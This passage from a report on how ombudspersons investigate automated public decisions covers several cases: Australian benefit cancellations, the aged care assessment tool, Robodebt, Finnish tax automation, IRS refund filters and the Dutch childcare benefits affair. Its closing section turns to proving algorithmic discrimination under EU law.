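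The Digital Omnibus amendments changed this in July 2026. Under the amended Article 77, a body requests the material from the market surveillance authority. The new text is wider on paper: it covers information as well as documentation, requires a machine-readable format, and no longer refers only to high-risk systems. But an equality body now depends on another regulator to pass the material on. That may be quicker than arguing with a reluctant supplier, or slower if the regulator is short of staff or has not collected the documents. The body keeps its other legal powers, so it can still go to the organisation directly if national law allows.

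All of this is less useful for now because the Omnibus postponed most of the duties in the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, those duties start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 77, 85 and 86 are outside that chapter, so they appear to apply already. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 for provisions without dates of their own.

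Those duties include writing technical documentation and keeping logs, so an equality body can request documents today that nobody yet has to create. Article 86 has a similar problem. It depends on the high-risk category, so an organisation could argue that it owes no explanation until the rules on that category apply, and a court may have to settle the point. Systems on the market before the new dates also get a grace period, so their documents may take even longer to become available.

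The law will still leave gaps after December 2027. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, which is short for a complaint that has to go through internal review first. The Polish company reached the Ombudsman almost two years after the closing date for proposals. The Act may also not cover many of the systems that people complain about most. Xenidis notes that some automated decision systems are not adaptive or autonomous enough to count as AI. The program that stopped Ms Dunne's benefit is probably one of them, because it only added up wages by the month. If so, her ombudsperson would have to use the older powers to demand the rule.

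## Checking an automated system against the law

Once an ombudsperson has a system's rules, the main test is to compare them with the statute, as in Ms Dunne's case. Investigators break the statute down into the questions that somebody must answer before making the decision. They then follow a case through the system and note who or what answered each question.

Investigators often don't need the source code of a fixed-rule system, because a reliable description of each step is enough. But they have to read the statute as it stood on the day of the decision, which may differ from the version the programmers used.

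### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australians who receive unemployment benefits must complete tasks such as agreeing to a job plan, applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018 the government has used a scheme called the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise people who repeatedly fail to do so. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and an agency called Services Australia pays the benefits and imposes the penalties. Both rely on a large, mostly automated computer system.

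A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia checks whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. Those it considers capable enter a "penalty zone", where they lose one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' payment for a second. A third failure ends the payment, and the person gets nothing for four weeks and has to apply again. Most of these people have little money in reserve, since the usual payment is below the estimated poverty line of 978 Australian dollars a fortnight for a single adult.

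Until April 2022, the statute required the decision-maker at the last stage to cancel the payment if someone had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may". The explanatory memorandum that accompanied the bill explained that cancelling might not be the appropriate response. For example, someone might miss a morning appointment but turn up later that day.

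The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets the amended law against what the two agencies did:

| Question under the law from April 2022 | Who answered it |
|---|---|
| Has the person persistently failed to meet the requirements? | The agencies, using the computer's record of failures |
| Is there a reasonable excuse for the latest failure? | A Services Australia official |
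| Is cancellation the right response to this person's failure? | Nobody |
| Does the payment stop? | The computer stopped it as soon as the official recorded that there was no excuse |

The agencies had not changed the software, and officials did not consider the new question themselves before recording the failure. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that cancelling the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024 was contrary to law.

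A person took part in each of these decisions, so an agency that counted only fully automated decisions might have left the system off its list, as some New South Wales agencies did with theirs. Comparing the system with the statute avoids this problem, because the investigator checks whether anyone considered the right question rather than whether a person took part.

Anderson's finding leaves open how many of the 964 people should have kept their payments, since an official who had considered the question might still have cancelled some of them. Illness, domestic violence and unsafe housing could already count as excuses, so officials had probably taken many people's circumstances into account. But someone with no good excuse for missing the morning appointment may still not deserve to lose a month's income. Parliament wanted to protect such people, and no one can now tell from the computer's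 records alone how many of the 964 were in that position.

### How the agencies missed the change

DEWR said the amendment was meant to "better reflect existing practice", so the process did not need to change. The explanatory memorandum gives this some support, since it also indicated that processes would stay the same. Anderson rejected the argument because Parliament had enacted a broad discretion, whatever officials had intended. He seems right, because job seekers are entitled to rely on the statute and the department's own lawyers had drafted the change.

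Neither the department's policy staff nor the lawyers had all the information needed to spot the fault. The policy staff knew that the computer cancelled payments automatically and assumed that the lawyers knew it too. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. They told the Ombudsman that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

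Services Australia nearly spotted the problem. When it saw a draft of the bill in April 2021, its staff asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and said a meeting on this and other points was "critically important". The two met four days later. DEWR wrote afterwards that the bill was intended to support existing processes and that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its work. The bill went to Parliament a month later. Services Australia could not give Anderson any record of how it had come to accept DEWR's position.

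After the law changed, neither agency's quality checks picked up the fault. DEWR tested its software before each release, but against business rules that nobody had updated, so a system that followed those rules would have passed. Services Australia checked whether the legislation supported decisions, but the staff who designed those checks also assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Anderson thought the agency's team for investigating cases of serious harm to customers was unlikely to have caught the error, for the same reason.

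The Ombudsman's general guide on automation tells agencies to test a system against the statute, retest it every time they modify it, and keep monitoring it. The first two steps would not have been enough here, because the agencies had not made any modifications. Agencies also need to retest a system when the law changes.

Parliament had foreseen some of the danger, and the same 2022 Act required the head of DEWR to issue a "digital protections framework", a set of binding rules on matters such as fairness, transparency and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the department still had only a draft. It had paused the work after the royal commission into Robodebt to keep the rules consistent with a government-wide reform of automated decisions. Anderson replied that the department could have issued the rules and amended them later.

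The computer system also had more ordinary faults, where it failed to do what DEWR intended. Two errors kept 1,165 job seekers in the penalty zone for too long. In February 2024 the department discovered that its fix for those errors had caused another, which imposed 99 wrong penalties on 73 people. The consulting firm Deloitte finished a review in June 2025 and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. An agency can find such bugs by testing software against its own rules, as DEWR eventually did, but finding the unlawful cancellations required a lawyer who knew how the system worked.

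### From warning to pause

External legal advisers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on it and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the warning, and made no public announcement. The final advice arrived in September 2024.

Anderson was unsure whether the department should have stopped cancelling payments immediately in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. He concluded that it knew enough to act by March 2024, but instead chose to let job seekers bear the risk that the cancellations were unlawful. If the 964 cancellations were spread evenly over the period, more than a hundred people lost their payments between the draft advice and the pause.

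The pause was also too narrow, because it covered only the power that the 2022 Act had changed, in section 42AF of the social security law. The system continued to cancel payments under section 42AM when people did not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. Another 45 people lost their payments this way before the department paused those cancellations too, on 24 September. In March 2025 the department stopped two further kinds of penalty.

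The department briefed the Ombudsman's staff only in late November 2024, and its head wrote to him on 4 December. Two days later the Australian Council of Social Service, a charity that campaigns against poverty, raised its own concerns about unlawful cancellations. Anderson thought the department should have told his office in July. Before the briefing, his staff could have received a complaint about a cancelled payment without knowing that the department already doubted whether the cancellation was legal.

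His investigation therefore explained a fault that others had discovered. Unlike the department, he also produced a formal finding of unlawfulness, an account of how the error survived for two years, and seven recommendations. The most forceful was that cancellations should not resume until the law, policies and computer system matched. Others were to put the missing digital protections framework in place, train staff annually, keep checking that the system complies with the law, and plan how to find and repair large errors quickly. Another was for a "placemat", a short guide for staff on who does what when the agencies draft legislation. The guide will help only if someone also has to sign off that the software matches the new Act.

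DEWR accepted all seven recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. Anderson left the fairness of the process and the agencies' efforts to put things right for a second report, published in December 2025. DEWR accepted the recommendations that report addressed to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025).

### An aged care tool that assessors cannot overrule

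In the cancellation cases, the system omitted the human judgement that the law required. The Ombudsman's next large investigation concerned a system for which the law itself did not provide for human judgement.

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home first need an assessment. The assessor enters the answers into a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then places the person in a funding class, and another sets their priority for help under Support at Home, a programme that started on 1 November 2025. The algorithm that sets the funding class is rules-based, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). The health department stresses that the tool is not AI and that its rules are in the Aged Care Rules 2025, the trade news site HelloCare (2025) reported.

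*The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that one in four people never meet the person who fills in their form, because assessors question them by phone. The tool has 622 questions, and only about a fifth of the answers affect the result, according to Kathy Eagar, an aged care researcher whom Weisenberger quotes. Eagar gave a Senate inquiry the example of two people whose needs were identical except for a one-point difference in the algorithm's score for daily functioning. One would qualify for about 80,000 Australian dollars and the other for about 41,000.

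Cut-offs of this kind are common in public benefits, and any system of funding classes will have people just on either side of a line. But cut-offs make errors more serious, so it matters a great deal whether an assessor who thinks a person is on the wrong side can move that person to the other side.

Guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, and the tool's design included buttons for doing so. The department removed the option when Support at Home began. HelloCare (2026), which is strongly critical of the change, reported that there was no announcement or public consultation. Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant who had served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of the group's intentions.

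The department had considered the matter. On 14 October 2025, less than three weeks before the launch, one official sent another an email marked as highly important with the subject "Dot points on override". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released the email under freedom of information law.

Requests for a review of assessment decisions soon rose sharply. Officials told a Senate hearing that the department had received 989 in the tool's first five months, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the opposition politician David Batt. That is about 200 a month, up from 14. The launch of a new programme, which tends to bring confusion and publicity, may explain some of the increase, but a fourteenfold rise is hard to explain by that alone.

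Aged Care Guide, an Australian information site for older people and their families, reports that reviewers confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on. Weisenberger reports that only 13% of completed reviews led to a different result and takes this as a sign that the algorithm's refusals almost always stand. The two sources probably count reviews differently, since 132 is about 13% of 989.

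A success rate of 59% is a strong reason to look into the tool, but it doesn't mean that the tool is wrong about most people. Those who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, and some may have won because an assessor entered an answer wrongly.

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed it in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight. Others thought the investigation was too limited. HelloCare objected in *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) that the office was examining complaints about the tool without examining the algorithm itself, a criticism that turned out to be partly right.

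### The Ombudsman's findings on the tool

In his report *Automation and Oversight in Aged Care*, published on 26 October 2026, Anderson found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The law gave assessors no authority to change a result, even when they judged it clinically inappropriate.

Anderson could treat the absence of human override as a fault in its own right because maladministration includes unreasonable conduct. An ombudsperson who could look only for unlawful conduct would have had trouble with this case, because the rules made the algorithm's result decisive and the software apparently followed them on this point.

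EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he also concluded that the publicly available information about the tool did not adequately explain how the answers produced a result. He said the tool was a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One was to give people affected by automated decisions a way to seek review, a plain-language explanation, and access to the business rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

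On 6 October, twenty days before the report came out, the department published information about the algorithm that sets the funding class. Anderson welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. Being able to reproduce a result is a useful standard for any disclosure. If an expert can enter Ms Dunne's wages into the published rule and get the same refusal, the authority has disclosed enough for others to check its decision.

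The department defended the tool by arguing that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. As evidence, it also cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the classification algorithm.

The argument about consistency has some force, because two assessors may judge the same person differently, and families will press an assessor who can raise someone's funding to do it. If many assessors gave way, people with less persistent relatives might wait longer. Anderson answered that a system with no room for human judgement in unusual cases is not satisfactory either, and that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". Treating people alike is fair only if the tool has recorded everything important about them. A strict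 rule will repeat the same mistake for everyone whose needs fall outside the questions that count.

The trials are weaker evidence than one would expect from their number because, as Anderson pointed out, they involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This probably also explains why the department could cite thousands of trials while critics could argue that it had never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. The department had tried out the questions, but not the current combination of questions, scoring and law without override.

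Anderson recommended legislation that would let the officials who make assessment decisions substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation but did not accept it, and referred to a narrower procedure for escalating complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding and priority, due to report in the first half of 2027.

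Parliament may act sooner. An opposition senator, Anne Ruston, has introduced a bill to restore human override, and in November 2026 a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to do the same, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Yesil, a doctor, adds that override would not fix the software flaws that cause people to be misclassified. Override also depends on someone noticing that a result looks wrong and being willing to act, and in Ms Dunne's case the clerk noticed nothing. But if the department recorded every override and the reason for it, the records would show where the algorithm most often goes wrong.

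### Results the Ombudsman did not test

Anderson's staff did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received the wrong result. He could therefore find that the safeguards were missing, but could not say how many people had needed them.

Outside experts have doubts about the results. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that errors compound because the tool combines 11 assessment scales, each with its own rate of error. This may be too pessimistic, because independent errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when a program adds up scores. The article's stronger point is that nobody has studied how well these assessments predict the services people need. It also suggests that the algorithm may give people systematically less than experts would, and adding more scales would not cancel that error.

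Investigators could test the tool directly by having experienced clinicians reassess a random sample of people without knowing its results, then comparing the clinicians' assessments with the tool's. This would be slow and costly, and the clinicians would disagree with each other about some people. But their disagreements would show how much consistency the department could realistically expect from human assessors.

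An ombudsperson has reasons to avoid judging whether a tool's results are accurate. The office knows administrative law, and a department would quickly challenge its opinion on how much nursing care someone needs. Findings on missing safeguards are easier to defend. But the department can keep claiming that the tool is accurate, and an older person whose funding is too low still has no evidence that it isn't.

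### Finland: whether the law allows automation at all

The Australian investigators assumed that the agencies had some legal authority to automate. In November 2019 Finland's Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, questioned whether the Finnish Tax Administration had such authority. People had complained about the agency, which was making large numbers of tax decisions without an official looking at them.

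Sakslin found that the legal basis for automated tax decisions was inadequate. Finland's constitution requires an Act of Parliament for any exercise of public power, and general provisions on tax procedure were not precise enough to authorise decisions by computer. The constitution also makes officials personally answerable for the lawfulness of what they do, and it was unclear who would answer for a decision that no official had made.

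A complaint body can challenge a whole system for lacking a legal basis without proving that any particular tax bill was wrong. But this approach does not distinguish correct decisions from incorrect ones, and an authority can fix the legal defect by getting a law passed.

Finland's law on automated decisions by public authorities took effect in May 2023. It allows authorities to decide cases automatically only under rules that people have written in advance, which excludes models that learn their own rules. The case must not require individual judgement, unless an official has already exercised it. A person who receives an unfavourable decision must be able to have a human reconsider it free of charge.

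The Australian cancellations would also have been unlawful under the Finnish law, because nobody had exercised the judgement that the statute required. The aged care tool is a harder case because it follows written rules, and the department could argue that those rules leave nothing to judge. The Finnish right to human reconsideration would then matter most, provided the person reconsidering could do more than rerun the same algorithm.

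### The United States: measuring how often a filter is wrong

The Taxpayer Advocate Service has examined automated decisions by measuring their results. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), uses computer filters to stop refunds that may be fraudulent. Some look for stolen identities, and others for false claims about income or tax already paid. Held refunds may take weeks or months to arrive, and people who need the money for rent often turn to the Advocate.

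That casework shows what kind of harm the filters do, but not how often they are wrong, because people with no complaint do not call. The Advocate therefore also uses IRS data on what happened to the returns the filters stopped. As an office within the tax agency, it can get such figures more easily than most outside complaint bodies. It reports to Congress every year on the most serious problems taxpayers face.

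Nina Olson, then the National Taxpayer Advocate, showed in her report for 2018 that well over half of the returns stopped by the IRS's identity theft filters were legitimate, and the same was true of the other filters. The IRS adjusts its filters regularly, so the 2018 figures are a poor guide to how the filters perform now.

The Advocate's "false positive rate" is the share of stopped returns that turn out to be legitimate. It is easy to confuse with the share of all honest taxpayers whose returns the filter stops, which is usually much smaller. Suppose 10,000 of a million returns are fraudulent, and a filter stops 9,000 of those along with 2% of the 990,000 honest returns, or 19,800. The Advocate's rate would be 69% (19,800 of the 28,800 stopped returns), even though the filter stops only 2% of honest returns.

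An agency will tend to prefer quoting the 2% and a complaint body the 69%, but both figures are correct and an investigator needs both. The 2% measures how likely an honest taxpayer is to be affected. The 69% shows that being stopped by the filter is weak evidence of fraud, so a person should review the return quickly. Whether the filter is reasonable also depends on how much fraud it prevents and how long honest people wait.

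The Advocate could calculate such a rate because the IRS can eventually check most returns, for example against the wages that employers report. The aged care tool's results can be checked only against the judgement of other assessors.

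## Two early investigations that did not stop the harm

Eight years before it found the payment cancellations unlawful, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated a much larger automated scheme, which the media had nicknamed Robodebt. It did not say whether the scheme was lawful, and the government went on raising debts by the same method for more than two and a half years. In 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman condemned the treatment of a group of parents, but thousands of other families waited years for the same recognition.

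### How averaging turned earnings into debts

Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office held only the totals that employers reported, usually for a whole year or a period of employment. Robodebt divided each total evenly across the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefit. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, asked the person to explain any difference online. If the person did not reply, or only confirmed that the annual total was right, the system treated the average as real earnings and raised a debt.

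Suppose Mr Costa earns 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the financial year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the second half. He truthfully reports that he is earning nothing during that time.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What he earned | 2,000 dollars each | Nothing |
| What the system assumed | 1,000 dollars each | 1,000 dollars each |
| Benefit he received | None | Full rate |

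The system treats him as having hidden 1,000 dollars a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts his benefit by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above 150, he would seem to have been overpaid 425 dollars each fortnight, or 5,525 dollars in all. In fact he owes nothing. The system also understates his earnings in the first half of the year, but that does not help him, because he claimed no benefit then.

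Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, and it favoured a few people with uneven earnings. But people who move on and off benefits often have irregular work.

Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, found real cases much like Mr Costa's. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes a Ms H, who left her job in November 2010 and then claimed benefit. The tax data showed her working for the whole financial year, so the system spread her pay across all of it and produced a debt of 5,874.53 dollars. She could not get payslips from the business, which had changed owners several times. The department eventually reduced her debt to zero.

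Officials had rarely used averaging before. In *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, members of the Ombudsman's investigation team, explain that a compliance officer used to ask the person for payslips and then, if necessary, get the records from the employer under legal powers. Officers could average the annual figure only after trying every other way to find the real one.

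Under Robodebt, the person had to find records going back up to six financial years, and the system applied the average if they failed. This saved much staff time. The department had been able to investigate about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the new system sent about 20,000 letters a week.

### What the Ombudsman examined in 2017

The online system started in July 2016 and was running at full scale by September. Between November and January, the Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about its debts. In January, 1,563 people contacted the office about benefits, up from 835 the previous July. Louise Macleod, a senior official at the office, proposed an own-initiative investigation because of press coverage and reports from community groups, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The investigation began on 10 January 2017.

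The 241 complaints gave little indication of the system's scale. In 2016 the department sent debt notices under the system to 126,571 people, roughly 500 for each complaint, though the two figures do not cover exactly the same period.

Glenn published his report three months later. He found that the first letters left out the helpline's phone number and did not properly explain that the department might average a person's income. Some people never received a letter because it went to an old address. He thought it unfair to expect people to find payslips from several years earlier, since the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years.

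His recommendations dealt with these faults. He wanted the department to:

- review some of the 10% recovery fees it had added to debts
- write clearer letters and on-screen messages, including about averaging
- help people collect evidence of their earnings
- improve its service and train its staff
- give extra support to a wider group of vulnerable people
- evaluate the system before expanding it, and then expand it gradually.

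The department accepted them. The changes probably helped people who still had their payslips or could get them. For those who could not, a clear warning that the department would average their income did not make the average correct.

Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to [the department] at the time". By that standard, Mr Costa's debt of 5,525 dollars would be accurate, because the department had only his annual total.

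Glenn also rejected the claim that the system had a 20% error rate. That figure was the share of people who explained the discrepancy and turned out to owe nothing, and it had been similar under the old manual process. But people who never replied could not be in that 20%, and they were the most likely to get an averaged debt. Glenn partly recognised this gap. The department had never estimated how many debts were too high, and he suggested it check a large sample, including people who had not responded.

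### Why the report did not rule on lawfulness

The statute calculates benefit from fortnightly income, as the investigation team noted in its paper. Nobody had established what Mr Costa earned in each fortnight on benefit, and an investigator who compared the system with the statute, question by question, would have asked who had done so.

Macleod told the royal commission into Robodebt, set up in 2022, that she could not persuade Glenn to include the team's concerns about averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Department misled independent watchdog on robodebt*. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reported that a draft had raised questions about legality that the final version left out.

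Glenn explained his decision in evidence, saying that his staff were worried but "couldn't land a crisp, contrary view" and that he could not decide the question either way (The New Daily, *Senior official claims department was double crossed on legality of robodebt*, 2023). He accepted that he should have sent the question to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then heard appeals against government decisions. The royal commission also criticised him for not getting or recommending outside legal advice, which it called a failure to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation" (The Canberra Times, *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*).

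Glenn's caution is understandable. An ombudsperson who wrongly declares a national scheme unlawful loses credibility, and the department's lawyers appeared to think this one was lawful. But he could have reported that the law was uncertain and that nobody had settled the question.

On 8 March 2017, a month before the report came out, tribunal member Terry Carney concluded that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so other people with the same sort of debt were unlikely to hear about his decision.

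### What the departments held back

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits law. Its lawyers had advised in 2014 that calculating entitlements from averaged income would be inconsistent with the statute. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes how the two departments dealt with the Ombudsman's questions.

Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017 and did not mention the 2014 advice. They then asked one of its authors for a new opinion, and she now wrote that averaging could be lawful as a last resort. The royal commission found that the second opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it.

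On 19 February Macleod asked for the legal basis for averaging. Staff drafted a reply with both opinions attached. The royal commission found that Serena Wilson, the department's deputy secretary, decided to leave out the 2014 opinion.

The Ombudsman's office received the 2014 advice anyway. Human Services had separately given the office a 2015 ministerial briefing, which Macleod used to ask Social Services about the need for a change in the law. On 1 March Social Services sent both opinions and said Human Services had adjusted its plans after hearing the lawyers' concerns. The royal commission called this explanation "plainly false". Social Services also withheld the instructions for the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the lawyers had been considering essentially the same method.

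Human Services did not give the Ombudsman its own lawyers' legal advice, although its chief counsel knew that the Ombudsman had asked for it. It also commented on the draft report. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) reports that Jason McNamara, a senior official there, readily admitted that he had been trying to influence the Ombudsman, and that a colleague had called the request for comments "a great opportunity" in an email.

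An authority's right to comment is a normal safeguard, because investigators make mistakes that the authority should be able to correct. It becomes a problem when the authority comments on the conclusions and the public cannot see what changed as a result.

The head of Social Services also commented, in a letter that Glenn printed as an appendix. He said that the system was operating in line with the law, but he had not checked and did not know about the 2014 advice. The royal commission found that Glenn gave this assurance substantial weight.

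In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared another Social Services official of corrupt conduct, though the royal commission had found that this official also misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions made during its investigation were not admissible in a criminal trial.

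### How ministers used the report

Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, used the report's wording to deflect criticism, although he knew it did not answer the main objections to the scheme. Both departments kept citing the report, including the letter in its appendix. When Michael Keenan took over in December 2017, officials told him that the Ombudsman had endorsed the system's ability to calculate debts accurately. Keenan told the royal commission that he had relied on the report. The commission thought a close reading would have shown him that it did not say what his officials claimed.

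The royal commission criticised the report as well as those who misused it. It said the report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" through "abstention from comment and a lack of clarity".

Official inquiries still disagree about what the 2017 report found. The National Anti-Corruption Commission summarises it as finding that the system complied with legal and policy requirements, whereas the royal commission treated it as leaving the legal question unanswered. A busy minister or a person with a debt could therefore hardly have been sure what it meant.

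The department had paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements and resumed it after the report. Over the next three financial years, it used averaging to calculate between 52% and 66% of debts. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who were caught up in the scheme and died by suicide, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

### The second review

In October 2018 the Ombudsman's office started checking whether the department had carried out the 2017 recommendations. This gave the office another chance to deal with the legal question.

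This time the draft report included a section on whether Robodebt was legal. The Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, sent it to Renée Leon, the head of Human Services, in February 2019. Madeleine Masterton had just challenged her Robodebt debt in the Federal Court. Leon asked Manthorpe to remove the section because it might affect the case, and wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". On 13 March he agreed to remove it.

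Two weeks later, government lawyers advised the department, in draft, that Masterton had good prospects of winning. Two days after that, the department received Manthorpe's final report and did not tell him its assurance had been wrong. The royal commission found that the assurance was misleading and that Leon's real aim was to avoid scrutiny.

Ombudspersons often leave a question to a court that is about to answer it, but no court answered this one. The department recalculated Masterton's debt days after she sued, and the government took steps in her case and a later one to avoid a ruling on averaging. Manthorpe therefore deferred to a judgment that the department was trying to prevent. He could have kept the section and added that the matter was before the court.

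The department then waited until September 2019 for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed that the method was unlawful. The government announced in November that it would no longer raise debts solely by averaging. It closed the scheme in June 2020 and later repaid the money.

### The reforms

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made five recommendations about the Ombudsman:

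| Recommendation | What it was meant to prevent | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty on agencies and their staff to help the Ombudsman | Officials answering requests selectively | Law since February 2025 |
| A right to facilities and assistance when inspecting an agency's records, like the Auditor-General's | Dependence on officials' own searches | Law since February 2025 |
| Agencies' lawyers to oversee replies to own-initiative investigations | Policy staff deciding which legal advice to send | The Ombudsman's office planned to tell its investigators to expect this |
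| A log of the Ombudsman's communications with the agency | Undocumented influence on reports | The office planned to update its investigation rules |
| Powers to refer questions to the new tribunal | Legal doubts that nobody resolves | The office supported carrying the powers over |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report* (2023), an internal document, sets out the office's plans and supports all five recommendations. The Parliament of Australia made the first two law in the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025*.

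The duty to assist covers preliminary inquiries and follow-up as well as full investigations, so it would have applied to Manthorpe's 2019 review. Investigators can now search an agency's electronic records themselves, in person or remotely, and it is an offence not to give them reasonable help. An agency can refuse remote access if it would put the security of its records at risk, but investigators can then inspect them on site.

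Part of the old problem was that the office had not used the powers it already had. According to *Introduction and key issues*, the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's report on the bill, an agency faced no penalty for ignoring a request, but refusing a formal notice could be an offence. In the Robodebt investigations the office made only requests, because it assumed that public servants would answer in good faith.

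Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, told the committee that the new law's changes were "piecemeal" and did not guarantee that an ombudsperson would be tough or that an agency would change its mind. Matthew Groves, a law professor, disagreed, pointing out that the government had also replaced the tribunal and revived an advisory council on administrative law. Both have a point. Direct access to the records would have led Macleod's team to the instructions for the 2014 advice, which would probably have exposed the false explanation. But the Act cannot make an ombudsperson publish a conclusion that the department disputes.

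### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance from the tax authority, which can later demand it back. In 2014 officials who suspected fraud at a childminding agency in Eindhoven stopped payments to parents who used it. The National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, investigated the treatment of 232 families and published his report, "No power play but fair play" (in translation), in August 2017. He judged the authority's approach disproportionately harsh and recommended that it apologise to the parents and compensate them.

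Van Zutphen, unlike Glenn, said plainly that the authority was in the wrong. But his report covered only the customers of one agency. The authority had treated thousands of other parents with similar severity, often demanding back a whole year's benefit over a small paperwork mistake, and a recommendation about 232 families did not oblige it to look for the others.

In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority reported on a part of the affair that parents could not have seen. The tax authority had kept records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted in 2014. It had also used nationality to look for organised fraud, and whether an applicant was Dutch was a factor in the model that automatically picked out risky applications. The data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax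 authority.

The two reports came out almost three years apart and answer different questions. Van Zutphen examined how officials treated people they already suspected, while the data protection authority examined how nationality affected whom they suspected. A parent's complaint about a stopped payment naturally prompts the first kind of inquiry. The second kind starts only when someone looks inside the selection system, and neither the letter to the parent nor the parent's file would have suggested doing that.

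In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. The government resigned the following month.

### Why the investigations did not stop the harm

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) says that missing documents and the department's failure to engage in good faith hampered the office's ability to decide whether Robodebt was lawful. This account is accurate but incomplete. The royal commission said the department's deception thwarted one of the best opportunities to end the scheme, but it also blamed deficiencies in the office's own processes. By 1 March 2017, the office had two opinions from the department that reached opposite conclusions, and Glenn has said that he doubted the department's advice at the time.

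Deference seems to me to fit the evidence better.

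## Proving discrimination by an algorithm before an equality body

Parents in the Dutch childcare affair could not see that the tax authority's model took nationality into account. Most people who suspect an algorithm of discrimination are in a similar position, because they know only their own result. EU law partly makes up for this by dividing the burden of proof. Someone who complains to an equality body only has to show facts that make discrimination plausible, and the organisation then has to prove that it did not discriminate.

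### The two steps of proof

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer refuses to hire women. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or practice looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The calendar-month rule that cut off Ms Dunne could be an example. Neither kind requires anyone to have intended the result.

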